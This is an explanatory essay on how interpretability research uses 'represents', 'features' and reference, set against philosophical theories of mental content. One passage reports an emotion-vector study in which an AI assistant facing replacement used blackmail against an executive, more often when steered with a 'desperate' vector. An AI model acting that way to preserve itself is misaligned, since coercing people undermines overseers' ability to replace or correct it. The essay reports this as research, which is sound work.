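# What "representation" and "reference" mean in interpretability research

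## The words in question and the claims they make

Interpretability researchers try to explain, in terms a person can follow, how AI systems produce their outputs. Those who work on mechanistic interpretability look for the explanation in the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. They write that a network "represents" a city, "encodes" the subject of a sentence, has a "feature" for the Golden Gate Bridge, or "knows" that a statement is false. Engineers use some of these words as convenient technical terms. Philosophers of mind have argued over the same words for decades, and everyone else uses several of them to talk about people.

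As a result, the same sentence can be read as a weak claim or a much stronger one. "The model represents desperation" may mean only that a statistical tool can predict something from a list of numbers, but a reader may think it means the model is in despair. Landau and Keren (2026) describe part of this gap in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They write that in machine learning, the word usually means just the form in which a model holds data internally so that it can work on them. In philosophy of mind, varying along with something in the world isn't enough for a state to represent it; the state must also play the right kind of role in the system. Landau and Keren accept the engineering usage but object when someone moves from it to the philosophical one without argument, as when researchers observe that the internal encodings of different models grow more alike with scale and conclude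 that the models are converging on the structure of reality.

### From text to activation vectors

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates the process with the word "cat". A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so that "cat" might become 1777. The network looks up 1777 in a table and retrieves a list of numbers, such as [0.41, …, 0.97]. This list, called a vector, passes through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens and transforms the result. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The most probable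 token might be "sleeps", which is added to the text before the process repeats.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a model named Gaperon, which has 32 layers and keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vector is a running total. Because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, only the last one has access to the whole text. The model predicts the next token from that position.

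An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one position in a text. For a text of 100 tokens, Gaperon computes 3,200 of these vectors, which contain about 13 million numbers in total. No engineer assigned meanings to these numbers. Training adjusted the network to improve its predictions, and researchers have to find out afterwards what the numbers stand for, if anything.

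### Directions, probes and interventions

A vector of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, but two dimensions are enough to show the main ideas. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the vector for the concept *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8]. A network that combines concepts by adding their vectors would encode "dogs jump" as [2.6, 1.5]. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that real networks work roughly like this.

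A direction is a line through the space of activation vectors, along which researchers measure or change an activation. In the example, the line through the origin and [0.6, 1.8] is the *jump* direction. Researchers measure how far an activation lies along it by projecting the activation onto the line, which gives about 2.25 for "dogs jump" and about 0.35 for "dogs" alone. The value for "dogs" is not zero because the two concept vectors are not at right angles, and such overlap also causes problems in real networks. Labeling an activation "jump" whenever its measurement exceeds 1 would be a crude version of a probe. A real probe is a small model that researchers train on many activation vectors with known labels, until it can predict the labels of vectors outside the training set. It works on recorded activations and does not change the network.

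In an intervention, researchers alter an activation while the network is running and see what happens to the output. They may remove part of the activation (ablation), swap in an activation from a different input (patching), or add a chosen direction (steering). Steering replaces the activation *a* with *a* + *s*·*d*, where *d* is the direction and *s* sets the strength. For example, adding the *jump* vector to the activation for "dogs" alone gives [2.6, 1.5], exactly the vector for "dogs jump". If the later layers receive only that vector, they must compute what they would have computed for "dogs jump".

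Braun found that the effect of steering real networks varies from one sample to the next and is unreliable for many target behaviours, probably because a single straight line approximates some of them badly. He considers it well supported that some properties have their own direction, but almost certainly false that all or nearly all do in language models.

Simple addition also loses word order, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum. McCoy and colleagues propose that networks combine each word's vector with a vector for its role in the sentence before adding. To test this, they give a network the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edit its activations to move "clever" from the subject's slot to the object's. The network's output is then what one would expect if the lawyer had been the clever one. So an activation can carry information about who has a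 property as well as which properties are present, and who has the property will matter a good deal for "desperation".

### Vehicle and content, meaning and reference

Researchers often conflate two senses of "feature", a common term in the field. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from a well-known 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues on image classifiers. In one sentence, features are "connected by weights", so they are inside the network. In another, neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of the dog.

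To avoid confusion, philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, and the content is what that state is about. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. The line doesn't need to share the river's properties, such as being wet. In a network, the vehicle might be the activity of a single unit or a direction in activation space, and the content might be a dog's head, positive sentiment, or desperation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this distinction splits one vague question into two, namely which properties a model represents and which parts of the model represent them. Answering one does not answer the other. A large philosophical literature offers several rival theories of what gives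 a vehicle its content.

A related distinction is between what a word means and what it refers to. Reference is the relation between a word or state and the thing in the world it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. The description determines which man the name refers to, but the name is not short for the description. That man might have died in childhood, so "Jack the Ripper committed the murders" could have been false, whereas "Jack the Ripper is Jack the Ripper" could not. People have used the name successfully for over a century without knowing who he was. Common nouns can also share a referent but differ in meaning, as "water" and "H₂O" do. The distinction matters for language models because even if a system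 reproduced everything English speakers say about water, whether its word "water" stands for the liquid could still be an open question.

### Four readings of one sentence

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They averaged the model's activations over short stories about desperate characters, subtracted the average across stories for many emotions, and called the result, after some cleaning, the "desperate" vector. Suppose someone sums up their work by saying "the model represents desperation". That sentence has at least four readings:

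- The decoding reading: a probe can decode desperation from the model's activations.
- The causal reading: the decoded state changes the model's output.
- The content reading: the state is about desperation, and it could be wrong.
- The psychological reading: the model is desperate.

The decoding reading uses "represents" in a weak sense. In this sense, a state represents something if it carries information about it, whether or not the network uses that information. Evidence for this kind of representation is comparatively easy to get. For instance, the "desperate" vector responded to a message from a user who had no job or savings and had just received an eviction notice, although the message never named the emotion.

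Researchers have to intervene to test the causal reading, because information can be present in an activation without affecting anything downstream. Sofroniew and colleagues steered an early version of the model in a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that another system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the assistant used blackmail in 22% of runs. It did so in 72% when the researchers added the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the typical length of an activation vector.

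The content reading uses "represents" in a strong sense, meaning that the state is about something, the system uses it as such, and it can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) explicitly requires that misrepresentation be possible. Suppose the "desperate" vector is highly active on a passage about a woman who is merely bored, and the model continues the story as though she were desperate. We would naturally call this a mistake, but it is one only if the state already had a content that the passage didn't fit. Otherwise, boredom is just one of the things that activate the vector.

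The phrase "about desperation" is also ambiguous. A state could represent only the concept of desperation, or it could represent a claim such as "this woman is desperate", and only the claim can be true or false. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Sofroniew and colleagues report that their vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text, and do not by themselves track any one character's state over time. Anyone who defends the content reading therefore has to explain what the state gets right or wrong, and about whom.

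The psychological reading comes from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, feelings and intentions. "He sold the car because he was desperate for money" is one example, and such explanations are often perfectly good. Chalmers considers belief and desire central to how people understand and predict one another, but notes Patricia and Paul Churchland's complaint that both terms are crude and as vague as ordinary language. This kind of explanation fits very well when an assistant turns to blackmail minutes before its replacement while a vector labelled "desperate" is strongly active.

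Interpretability papers may claim that a state is decodable, that it affects the output, or that it has a certain content. Even together, these claims don't entail that the model is desperate. When a calm psychiatrist judges that her patient is desperate, something in her brain carries information about the patient's desperation and changes what she does next. It is about desperation, and she may be mistaken, but she is not desperate herself. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, which can represent fear while attributing it to a fictional character, a user or a persona. It adds that an internal state can influence behaviour without producing any experience.

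This does not prove that the model lacks desperation. Someone could reach the psychological reading by adding a premise, for example that whatever plays the causal role of desperation is desperation. That premise is contested, and steering experiments do not test it. Even someone who accepts it has to check whether anything in the model plays that role. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubts that anything does, arguing that an emotion in animals reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, whereas the states in Claude alter the output without that wider reorganisation.

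### Stipulating a meaning

An author who wants only one of these readings can say so with a stipulative definition, which declares how a text will use a word, whatever the word ordinarily means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, and nobody can object that the word really means something else. A descriptive definition reports existing usage and has to fit it. A philosopher's definition of "know" is open to objection if it counts lucky guesses as knowledge.

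A paper may define "represents" so that a network represents a property whenever a linear probe predicts that property better than chance. Other people mean more by the word, but that is no objection to the definition. The definition does, however, make "the network represents desperation" a weaker claim that is easier to establish, and a result under that definition is no evidence for the content reading or the psychological one.

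Many definitions in this field fall between stipulation and report. They keep some central uses of a word and stipulate the rest, and philosophers call them explications. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the Sonnet study for general readers, explains that describing the model as acting "desperate" means pointing at "a specific, measurable pattern of neural activity" that affects behaviour. This has the form of a stipulation, but the choice of word isn't arbitrary, because the researchers derived the pattern from stories about desperate people and steering with it makes drastic acts more likely. Their usage keeps the ordinary link between desperation and drastic action but leaves out the feeling. The summary says that none of the findings settle whether language models feel anything.

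Unlike "Raimex", which had no associations when it entered the language, "desperate" has a meaning readers have known all their lives, so they can accept the new definition on one page and return to the ordinary one by the next.

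## What philosophical theories require of a representation

A state represents something in the strong sense only if it is about that thing and could misrepresent it. Physics and biology don't offer an obvious model of how a pattern of firing neurons, or a list of numbers, could do this. Shea (2018) admits in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that philosophers have no agreed answer, although psychologists and neuroscientists routinely and successfully explain behaviour using representations.

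The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two questions about representation. The status question is what makes a state a representation at all. The content question is why a representation has the particular content it has, for example why a thought is about blossoms forming rather than pigs flying. Most of the debate has been about the content question.

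Philosophers want to explain content without assuming that something else already has it. People can give a mark a meaning by agreement, as they did with "%" for percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls such meaning derived, and derived meaning can't explain thought because it depends on what people already think. The label "desperate" on an activation vector has derived meaning. Whether the vector would be about desperation if nobody had labelled it is a question about underived content, which most of the theories below try to explain.

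The philosopher William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must show that it does the job of representing, so that the word explains something that calling the state a cause does not. A gun's firing pin is his example of something that fails this test. The pin carries information about the trigger, because it reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and the gun depends on that movement to fire. But this causal account already explains everything the pin does, so saying that the pin represents the trigger adds nothing. A state in a neural network could likewise carry information and affect the output without being a representation.

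Martínez (2025) says in *Mental Representation* that cognitive scientists posit representations to explain how a system performs a task. Shea adds that correct representations explain success and incorrect ones explain failure. For example, a man who thinks it is fifteen minutes earlier than it is reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after his train has left. He would have gone to the station in the same way if his belief had been true, since its truth depends on the actual time and not on anything in his head. But he missed the train because the belief was false. A theory that doesn't allow representations to be wrong can't give this kind of explanation.

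### A detector that fires on foxes

Suppose a detector fires on 95 of 100 cats and on 20 of 100 foxes. It may represent "cat", in which case 20 of its firings are mistakes. Or it may represent "cat or cat-like fox", where a cat-like fox is any fox that sets it off, in which case none of its firings are mistakes. This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous. Any mistaken firing can be reclassified as correct by adding its cause to the content with an "or".

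The table shows the number of mistakes under each of four candidate contents. A silence counts as a mistake if it means "nothing of that kind here" when something of that kind is present.

| Candidate content | Wrong firings | Wrong silences |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20 | 5 |
| Cat or cat-like fox | 0 | 5 |
| Cat or fox | 0 | 85 |
| Whatever sets the detector off | 0 | 0 |

The measurements are the same in every row. Testing ten thousand more foxes would give a better estimate of the 20% but would not show whether those firings are mistakes.

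The most probable cause of a detector's firing doesn't reliably pick out the right row, because it can change while the detector stays the same. Cats caused 95 of the 115 firings, or 83%, so by this standard the detector represents cats. In a wood with 100 cats and 1,000 foxes, the same detector, firing at the same rates, would fire on 95 cats and 200 foxes. Only 32% of its firings would then come from cats, and the most probable cause would be a fox.

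A better rule might assign as content whatever the firing makes more probable. In the wood, a firing raises the probability of a cat from 9% to 32% and lowers that of a fox from 91% to 68%, so this rule allows "cat" and excludes "fox". But the firing also raises the probability of "cat or cat-like fox" from 27% to 100%, so the rule also allows that content. Shea points out that a disjunction of conditions is more likely than either condition alone, so a theory that ties content to raised probability faces an especially acute form of the problem.

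Theories built only from probabilities also have trouble explaining how a representation can be about a distant object. The detector's firing correlates more closely with the pattern of light on its sensor than with cats, yet we want to say that it represents the cat. Philosophers call this the distality problem. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober call solving this problem and the disjunction problem together "the hard problem" for such theories, and they check 8 basic theories and 240 hybrids against it.

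### Theories that start from causes

Fred Dretske (*Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, 1981) started from a strict notion of information. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and the state guarantees it, given suitable background conditions. The detector's firing does not guarantee a cat, so it indicates "cat or cat-like fox" rather than "cat". Restricting the background conditions to good light could help if all 20 foxes appeared in poor light, because a firing would then guarantee a cat. But Fodor asked why the state should still mean "cat" in poor light, rather than meaning "cat" in good light and "cat or fox" in poor light.

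Indication also can't be false, since a state indicates a cat only if there is one. Dretske therefore proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something, and that this something is its content. Things can fail to perform their functions, as a broken thermometer does, so representations can be false. If the detector has the function of indicating cats, its 20 firings on foxes are errors.

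A theory that appeals to function has to say what the function is. Dretske himself illustrated the difficulty with ocean bacteria that can't live with much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point towards magnetic north, which leads them down into oxygen-poor sediment. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. Whether the internal magnets then misrepresent anything depends on their function. If their function is to indicate oxygen-poor sediment, they misrepresent where it is. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they work correctly even though the bacteria die. Evolution favoured both functions, because the magnets lead the bacteria to the sediment by pointing north.

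Dretske hoped that learning could settle such cases. A teacher trains the detector on real cats, and if a fox sets it off after training ends, that is an error. Fodor objected that if such a fox had appeared on the last day of training, it would have set the detector off too, so the detector may just as well have learned "cat or cat-like fox". Dretske can't rule out this reading by appealing to the teacher's intention to teach the detector about cats, because his theory can't use the content of the teacher's intentions to explain the detector's content. The same problem arises for a neural network whose training images include no foxes, since its training errors are identical under both readings.

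Fodor's own theory does without functions and teachers. His idea was that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses don't depend on mistakes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a state means "cat" if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that cats cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, its power to do so depends on cats' power to do so, and the dependence does not run the other way.
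3. The dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The last condition is meant to rule out cases like Pavlov's dogs. The bell made them salivate only because food had done so before, but their salivation doesn't mean food.

To apply the theory to the detector, we ask what would happen if we broke each link. Suppose that making the detector ignore cats would also make it ignore the 20 foxes, because they set it off only by looking like cats. Suppose also that we could make it ignore those foxes, say by adding a check on muzzle length, without changing its response to cats. Then the fox link depends on the cat link but not the other way around, so the detector represents "cat" and the 20 firings are errors. But if those foxes look exactly like cats to the camera, we can't break either link without breaking the other, and the theory doesn't give the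 detector the content "cat" or the content "fox".

Adams and Aizawa argued that condition 2 would almost never hold in a brain, because an electrode can make a neuron fire whether or not cats can. It would hardly ever hold in a neural network either, because researchers can set an activation to any value. Critics also ask why foxes' power to trigger the state should depend on cats' power to do so. The natural answer is that the state already means "cat" and foxes get mistaken for cats, but this assumes the meaning that the theory was supposed to explain. Fodor's conditions also do little to meet Ramsey's demand, because they don't cover what the system does with the state.

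### What the consumer needs

Ruth Millikan's theory, a form of teleosemantics, puts much more weight on what happens after the state occurs. On her account, a representation stands between a producer that generates it and a consumer that responds to it, and natural selection or learning has fitted the two to each other. Its content is roughly the condition that had to hold for consumers to do their job in the way that led to their survival. When a frog sees a small, dark, moving object, its visual system produces a signal and its prey-catching system shoots out the tongue. Past frogs benefited from this when there was food there. The light on their retinas didn't feed them, so the signal means something like "frog food here now" rather than "pattern of light".

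The alarm calls of vervet monkeys are signals that can be observed directly. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter in *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, describes how the monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive, so the first is true when a leopard is present, the second when an eagle is, and the third when a snake is.

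Now suppose that neurons with our detector's response rates evolved in mice, and that the mice freeze whenever the neurons fire. On one island, cats eat mice but foxes don't. Freezing there has only helped mice when a cat was near, so the firing means "cat" and the 20 firings at foxes are false alarms. On another island, foxes hunt mice too. There the firing means something like "predator", so the 20 firings at foxes are correct, and the neurons err instead by missing the other 80. The neurons and their responses are the same on both islands. The error rate matters little, because the signal only has to have matched the world often enough for mice to benefit from acting on it. If freezing does a mouse little harm compared with being eaten, an alarm can mean "predator" even if it is usually false.

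Millikan's theory also gives the state something like a job, because the consumer relies on the state to deal with something the consumer can't access directly. A follower of Ramsey can still ask whether the frog's signal is more than a relay between eye and tongue.

The philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment illustrates an objection to the theory's dependence on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living man. The copy would walk and talk as the man does, but no selection or learning has shaped it, so on the classical versions of teleosemantics its states are not about anything. Many people find that hard to accept. Defenders can reply that intuitions about such an improbable case are poor evidence, and they already hold that two physical replicas can differ in what they think about.

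What evolution selected for is also less clear than it seems. Fodor raised this doubt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with imaginary rabbits that freeze at the sight of dogs. Rabbits that freeze at anything dog-like do just as well, so there seems to be no reason to say that selection favoured sensitivity to dogs rather than to dog look-alikes. A reply of the kind Millikan developed is that dogs eat rabbits and mere look-alikes don't. A critic can respond that the best explanation of the rabbits' survival may mention only predators of a certain kind, in which case the content would not include "dog" at all.

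*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) raises a problem for the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Perhaps nothing in the world is really coloured, and our colour experiences are wrong in the same way every time, whereas the cat detector is right about cats most of the time. All three theories derive a state's content from some relation between the state and the condition it tracks, so they have difficulty allowing for a constant error.

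### Shared structure

A map represents a town partly because distances between its symbols mirror distances between places. Some philosophers think that mental representations work the same way, with relations among internal states corresponding to relations among things in the world. Paul Churchland proposed that a set of representations of faces picks out particular people by the pattern of similarities among the representations. Ramsey thinks that maps and models meet his demand, because someone who uses a map to find the station succeeds because the map matches the town.

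For a theory of this kind, a single unit that is either on or off has too little structure to represent anything by itself. We would have to look at the whole system and find, for example, that its states for cats are closer to its states for foxes than to its states for lorries. A state would then represent "cat" because its position among the other states matches the position of cats among animals and vehicles. If a fox produced a state in the cat position, that would be an error.

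Structural correspondences are too easy to find. A plan of nine streets crossing nine others matches many towns, as well as a chessboard. For this reason, Shea calls the idea that correspondence alone is enough for representation implausibly liberal, though he keeps correspondence as an ingredient. Defenders usually add that the system must use the correspondence to guide what it does, be able to do so when the thing represented is absent, and be able to detect when the match has failed. The account then relies on use to explain much of what structure was meant to explain.

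This bears on the earlier claim that AI models are converging on the structure of reality, which comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues. The evidence comes from a measure called kernel alignment. For every pair of inputs, researchers calculate how similar one model's internal encodings of the two are, producing a table of similarities. They do the same for a second model and compare the tables. Huh and colleagues found that the tables agree more closely as models get larger and score better on benchmarks, even when one model works with images and the other with text.

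Landau and Keren object that this kind of comparison cannot determine what the encodings are about. It shows that two systems arrange their inputs in similar ways, but it cannot distinguish a correct representation from an error or a mere correlation. Suppose two models each contain the cat detector, and it fires on the same 95 cats and 20 foxes in both. Their tables could match perfectly, and we still could not tell whether both represent cats and make the same 20 mistakes, or both represent cats and cat-like foxes and make none.

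The extent of convergence is also in some doubt. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger models offer more chances for spurious correlation. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported alignments disappeared, though some modest, local ones remained.

None of this refutes the hypothesis. Its defenders can still claim that models converge on a shared statistical picture of their training data, which Landau and Keren accept as a more modest reading. Landau and Keren think that to support a claim about reality, researchers would have to identify the vehicles inside a model, show how each contributes to success or failure at a task, and trace its causal role. They see mechanistic interpretability as a way to do this.

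### Success at a task

Shea uses both correlation and structure, which he calls exploitable relations because a system can use either. Such a relation fixes a state's content only if it helps to explain how the system performs what he calls a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances. The outcome must also be one that somebody designed the system to produce, or one that has been stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback, or by its contribution to keeping the organism alive.

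The relation also has to explain success directly, not through another relation. On the island where only cats are dangerous, the mouse's neurons correlate with both cats and pointed ears. The correlation with ears is useful only because cats have pointed ears, so the correlation with cats is the one that explains why the mouse survives. The neurons therefore represent "cat", and the 20 foxes are errors.

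Unlike most philosophers in this debate, Shea doesn't separate the status question from the content question. Any state that has content under his conditions is a representation. His reply to commentators on the book also offers an answer to Ramsey. Shea argues that stabilising processes favour robust outcomes, and that relying on exploitable relations and internal computation is a good way to achieve robustness. If so, it is no accident that the same systems tend to have stabilised outcomes, internal states that correlate with the world, and computations over those states. To call the states representations is to explain the system's success by all of this together. The firing pin helps fire the gun, but nothing about the gun requires that kind of explanation.

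Shea's conditions are also easier for Swampman to meet. His states would have no settled content at first, but they could acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from what went well or badly. Landau and Keren find this promising for language models, which have learned but never evolved. It is harder to say whether training gives the models' states the right kind of function.

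To apply Shea's account, we need to know what task the system performs. If it performs several, or if we can describe one task in several ways, its states may have several contents or a somewhat indeterminate one. Shea also limits the account to what he calls subpersonal representations, such as the brain states that track passers-by as someone walks down a street, and sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness. If a state in a neural network met all his conditions, it would have content, but his theory would not let us conclude that the network believes or wants anything.

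### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that such theories have a single fact about content to find, at least for the states in computational theories of the mind. In *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and later work, she distinguishes two kinds of content. A state's mathematical content comes from the function that the system computes. An early stage of vision, for example, takes in light intensity values and computes a particular smoothed version of them. It would compute the same function in a different environment, or if its inputs came from an ear. The theory of how the system works needs this mathematical description. When scientists also say that the states represent edges, they add what Egan calls a gloss, which helps people see how computing that function lets the animal get around in its environment.

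On Egan's view, the detector computes a function from images to "on" or "off", and what it represents depends on what we are trying to explain. A biologist who wants to know how mice on the first island avoid being eaten will say that the neurons represent cats and are wrong about 20 foxes. Someone who studies which shapes the neurons can tell apart will say that they represent a cat-like outline and make no errors on the foxes. Both are right, provided that each gloss fits the system's actual connections to its surroundings, and no further fact decides between them. Egan therefore has no disjunction problem. But her view makes error relative to an explanatory interest, so the detector and its history alone no longer determine whether it "could be wrong".

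She can reply to Ramsey that the word "represents" is useful because it makes an explanation intelligible to us, without naming any extra ingredient in the system. Shea thinks this kind of explanation captures something more objective. He argues that we can't understand why a pattern of neural activity produces a certain behaviour without taking the activity to be about things in the animal's environment.

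Egan's account fits well when a researcher looks at what activates a direction in a network and then labels that direction "desperate". It may also be the most a researcher can claim without adopting one of the other theories.

### Carrying information and using it

Scientists rarely commit to any of these theories when they write "represents", and they don't all mean the same thing by it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the usage in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. They start from four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the format makes the information easy to extract, and the system actually uses it. A state can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the signals leaving the eye carry the useful information that a cat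 is present, but the brain has to process them extensively before that information is easy to extract. The texture of a maze's walls might be easy to extract from a rat's brain but not help the rat get through the maze.

At Level 1, a state represents anything it statistically depends on, as long as the dependence isn't spurious. Your heart rate represents your excitement, and every layer of a neural network represents its input. This weak sense of "represents" is common in machine learning. It lets researchers compare encodings mathematically without first having to argue which of them are really representations. But it doesn't allow for misrepresentation. In an example from Baker and colleagues, someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eye reaches left for an object on the right. The visual system carries as much information about where things are as it did without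 the glasses, so at Level 1 it isn't misrepresenting anything. Similarly, the detector represents cats, the category "cats or cat-like foxes", and a pattern of light, all at once.

Level 2 adds that the information must be useful, or in a usable format, or both. The standard test is whether a simple decoder, usually a linear one, can extract it. Either requirement makes error possible. If we assume the task is to find cats, firing on a fox is an error. Alternatively, a complicated boundary might perfectly separate the activation vectors for cats and foxes when a straight one can't. If the rest of the system can draw only straight boundaries, the foxes that fall on the cats' side count as misrepresented.

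In both cases the error depends on an assumption the researcher supplied. Someone who assumes a different task or a more powerful decoder will find different contents and different mistakes, and Level 2 provides no way to settle who is right. It also can't show that the system uses the state.

At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. Suppose a person watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many states in the brain carry information about the direction of particular dots or clusters, but only those that influence the judgement count as representations at this level. For a language model, Baker and colleagues would want to see that intervening on a state predictably changes the output.

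Error at this level concerns particular failures. If a robot's hand closes where there is no object, we look for the internal state that made the hand move as though one were there. Sometimes the state is accurate and a later part of the system misuses it, which is how Baker and colleagues would now describe the person in prism glasses.

Even so, a state's causal role does not determine what it represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to small moving spots and makes the tongue snap, but they still argue over whether it represents frog food or small moving objects. A stroke would also change the frog's behaviour, without representing anything. To show that a state represents prey, one has to show that it has the particular effects a representation of prey would have, which requires assumptions about the frog's goals.

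Baker and colleagues stress that the levels are not a ranking. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound can't yet do anything with its meaning, so Level 3 excludes the stored pattern, even though it will matter once the person learns the language. They also point out that "used" leaves open who the user is, which might be the whole animal, a later stage of processing, or someone outside. A scientist who measures blood oxygen in the brain can use it as a sign of neural activity without assuming that the brain uses it as a sign of anything. A researcher who trains a probe on a network's activations is also an outside user, and the only one unless the network turns out to use the activations too.

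At a computational neuroscience conference in 2024, the team informally polled visitors to their poster, asking them to mark the level at which they think about representations and the level at which they publish. The answers from this small and particular audience varied a good deal. Some visitors marked a lower level for publishing than for thinking, but none marked a higher one.

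## How interpretability papers define "represents"

Researchers who study language models use "represents" at all three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish, and many papers don't specify which. Suppose a model is given a passage in French, and a researcher reports that the model represents the language of the passage. The researcher could mean at least four things.

In the loosest usage, every activation vector the model computes from the passage is a representation. Williams and colleagues note that this usage sometimes occurs in machine learning research, but they reserve the word for components whose function is to encode information about things outside the system. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) adds the requirement that a representation capture information relevant to a later task. This excludes very little, because a network that had lost all the relevant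 information couldn't do the task.

The researcher could also mean that a probe can distinguish French from English, which is the decoding reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes probes as tests of whether activations "encode" a piece of information.

The causal reading is more demanding. On this reading, a direction represents French if adding it to the model's activations makes the model write in French. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish this idea from decoding and try to connect the two. Some philosophers require more than an effect on the output. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a proposal that the model must also use the internal state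 in a way that explains its success at the task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criteria, one of which is that misrepresentation must be possible.

Finally, the researcher may have an algorithm in mind, such as "identify the language, then pick a word in it". An activation represents the language if it has the same causal role in the network as the "language" variable has in the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes this precise with causal abstraction, which matches the parts of a network to the variables of a simpler algorithm. The same network can be matched to the same algorithm in several ways, so what an activation represents under this definition may depend on which match the researcher uses.

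| What "represents" amounts to | Exact wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Any activation vector at all | "any (non-constant) function of some data counts as a representation of that data" | Baker and colleagues, on the loosest usage |
| Any activation vector at all | "any intermediate activation pattern" | Williams and colleagues, on a usage they don't adopt |
| Any activation vector, if it keeps task information | "transformed versions of input data that capture relevant information for downstream tasks" | *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* |
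| A property that a probe can decode | "the probability of a concept value can be measured with a linear probe" | Park and colleagues, on measurement |
| A property that a probe can decode | "assess whether a model's activations encode particular information" | Barez and colleagues, on probes |
| A direction whose change alters the output | "can be changed, without changing other concepts, by adding a suitable steering vector" | Park and colleagues, on intervention |
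| A structure that predicts a concept and alters the output | "predictive of, and causally relevant to, the presence or expression of c" | Barez and colleagues, on features |
| A state that alters the output, with further conditions | "play a causal role in the mechanisms generating the LLM's robust X-related behavior" | Beckmann and Queloz |
| A state that alters the output, with further conditions | "representations are Causes of the model's behaviour" | Ayonrinde and Jaburi |
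| A variable in an algorithm | "We formally view representations as abstractions of circuits" | *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* |

A single paper can appear in more than one row. Park and colleagues deliberately separate the senses, but Barez and colleagues use them inconsistently. When they discuss probes, activations "encode" whatever a classifier can predict from them. Their boxed definition of a feature also requires causal relevance. Yet they also write that many features extracted by a popular method may be non-causal, in which case they would not count as features under that definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "feature" both for variables in the model's computation and for properties of the input.

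Fabien, a researcher at the AI auditing organisation SaferAI, notices a shift of this kind in his own work. He says that a direction encodes a concept if the part of each activation along the direction depends only on the concept and the remainder depends on everything else. To test this for gender, he swaps the parts along the direction between the activations for "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If the direction encodes gender, each sentence should then produce the other's output. But the swap could also work if the remainders also depended on gender and the later layers ignored the difference. The direction would then pass the test without meeting the definition, as Fabien acknowledges in a footnote.

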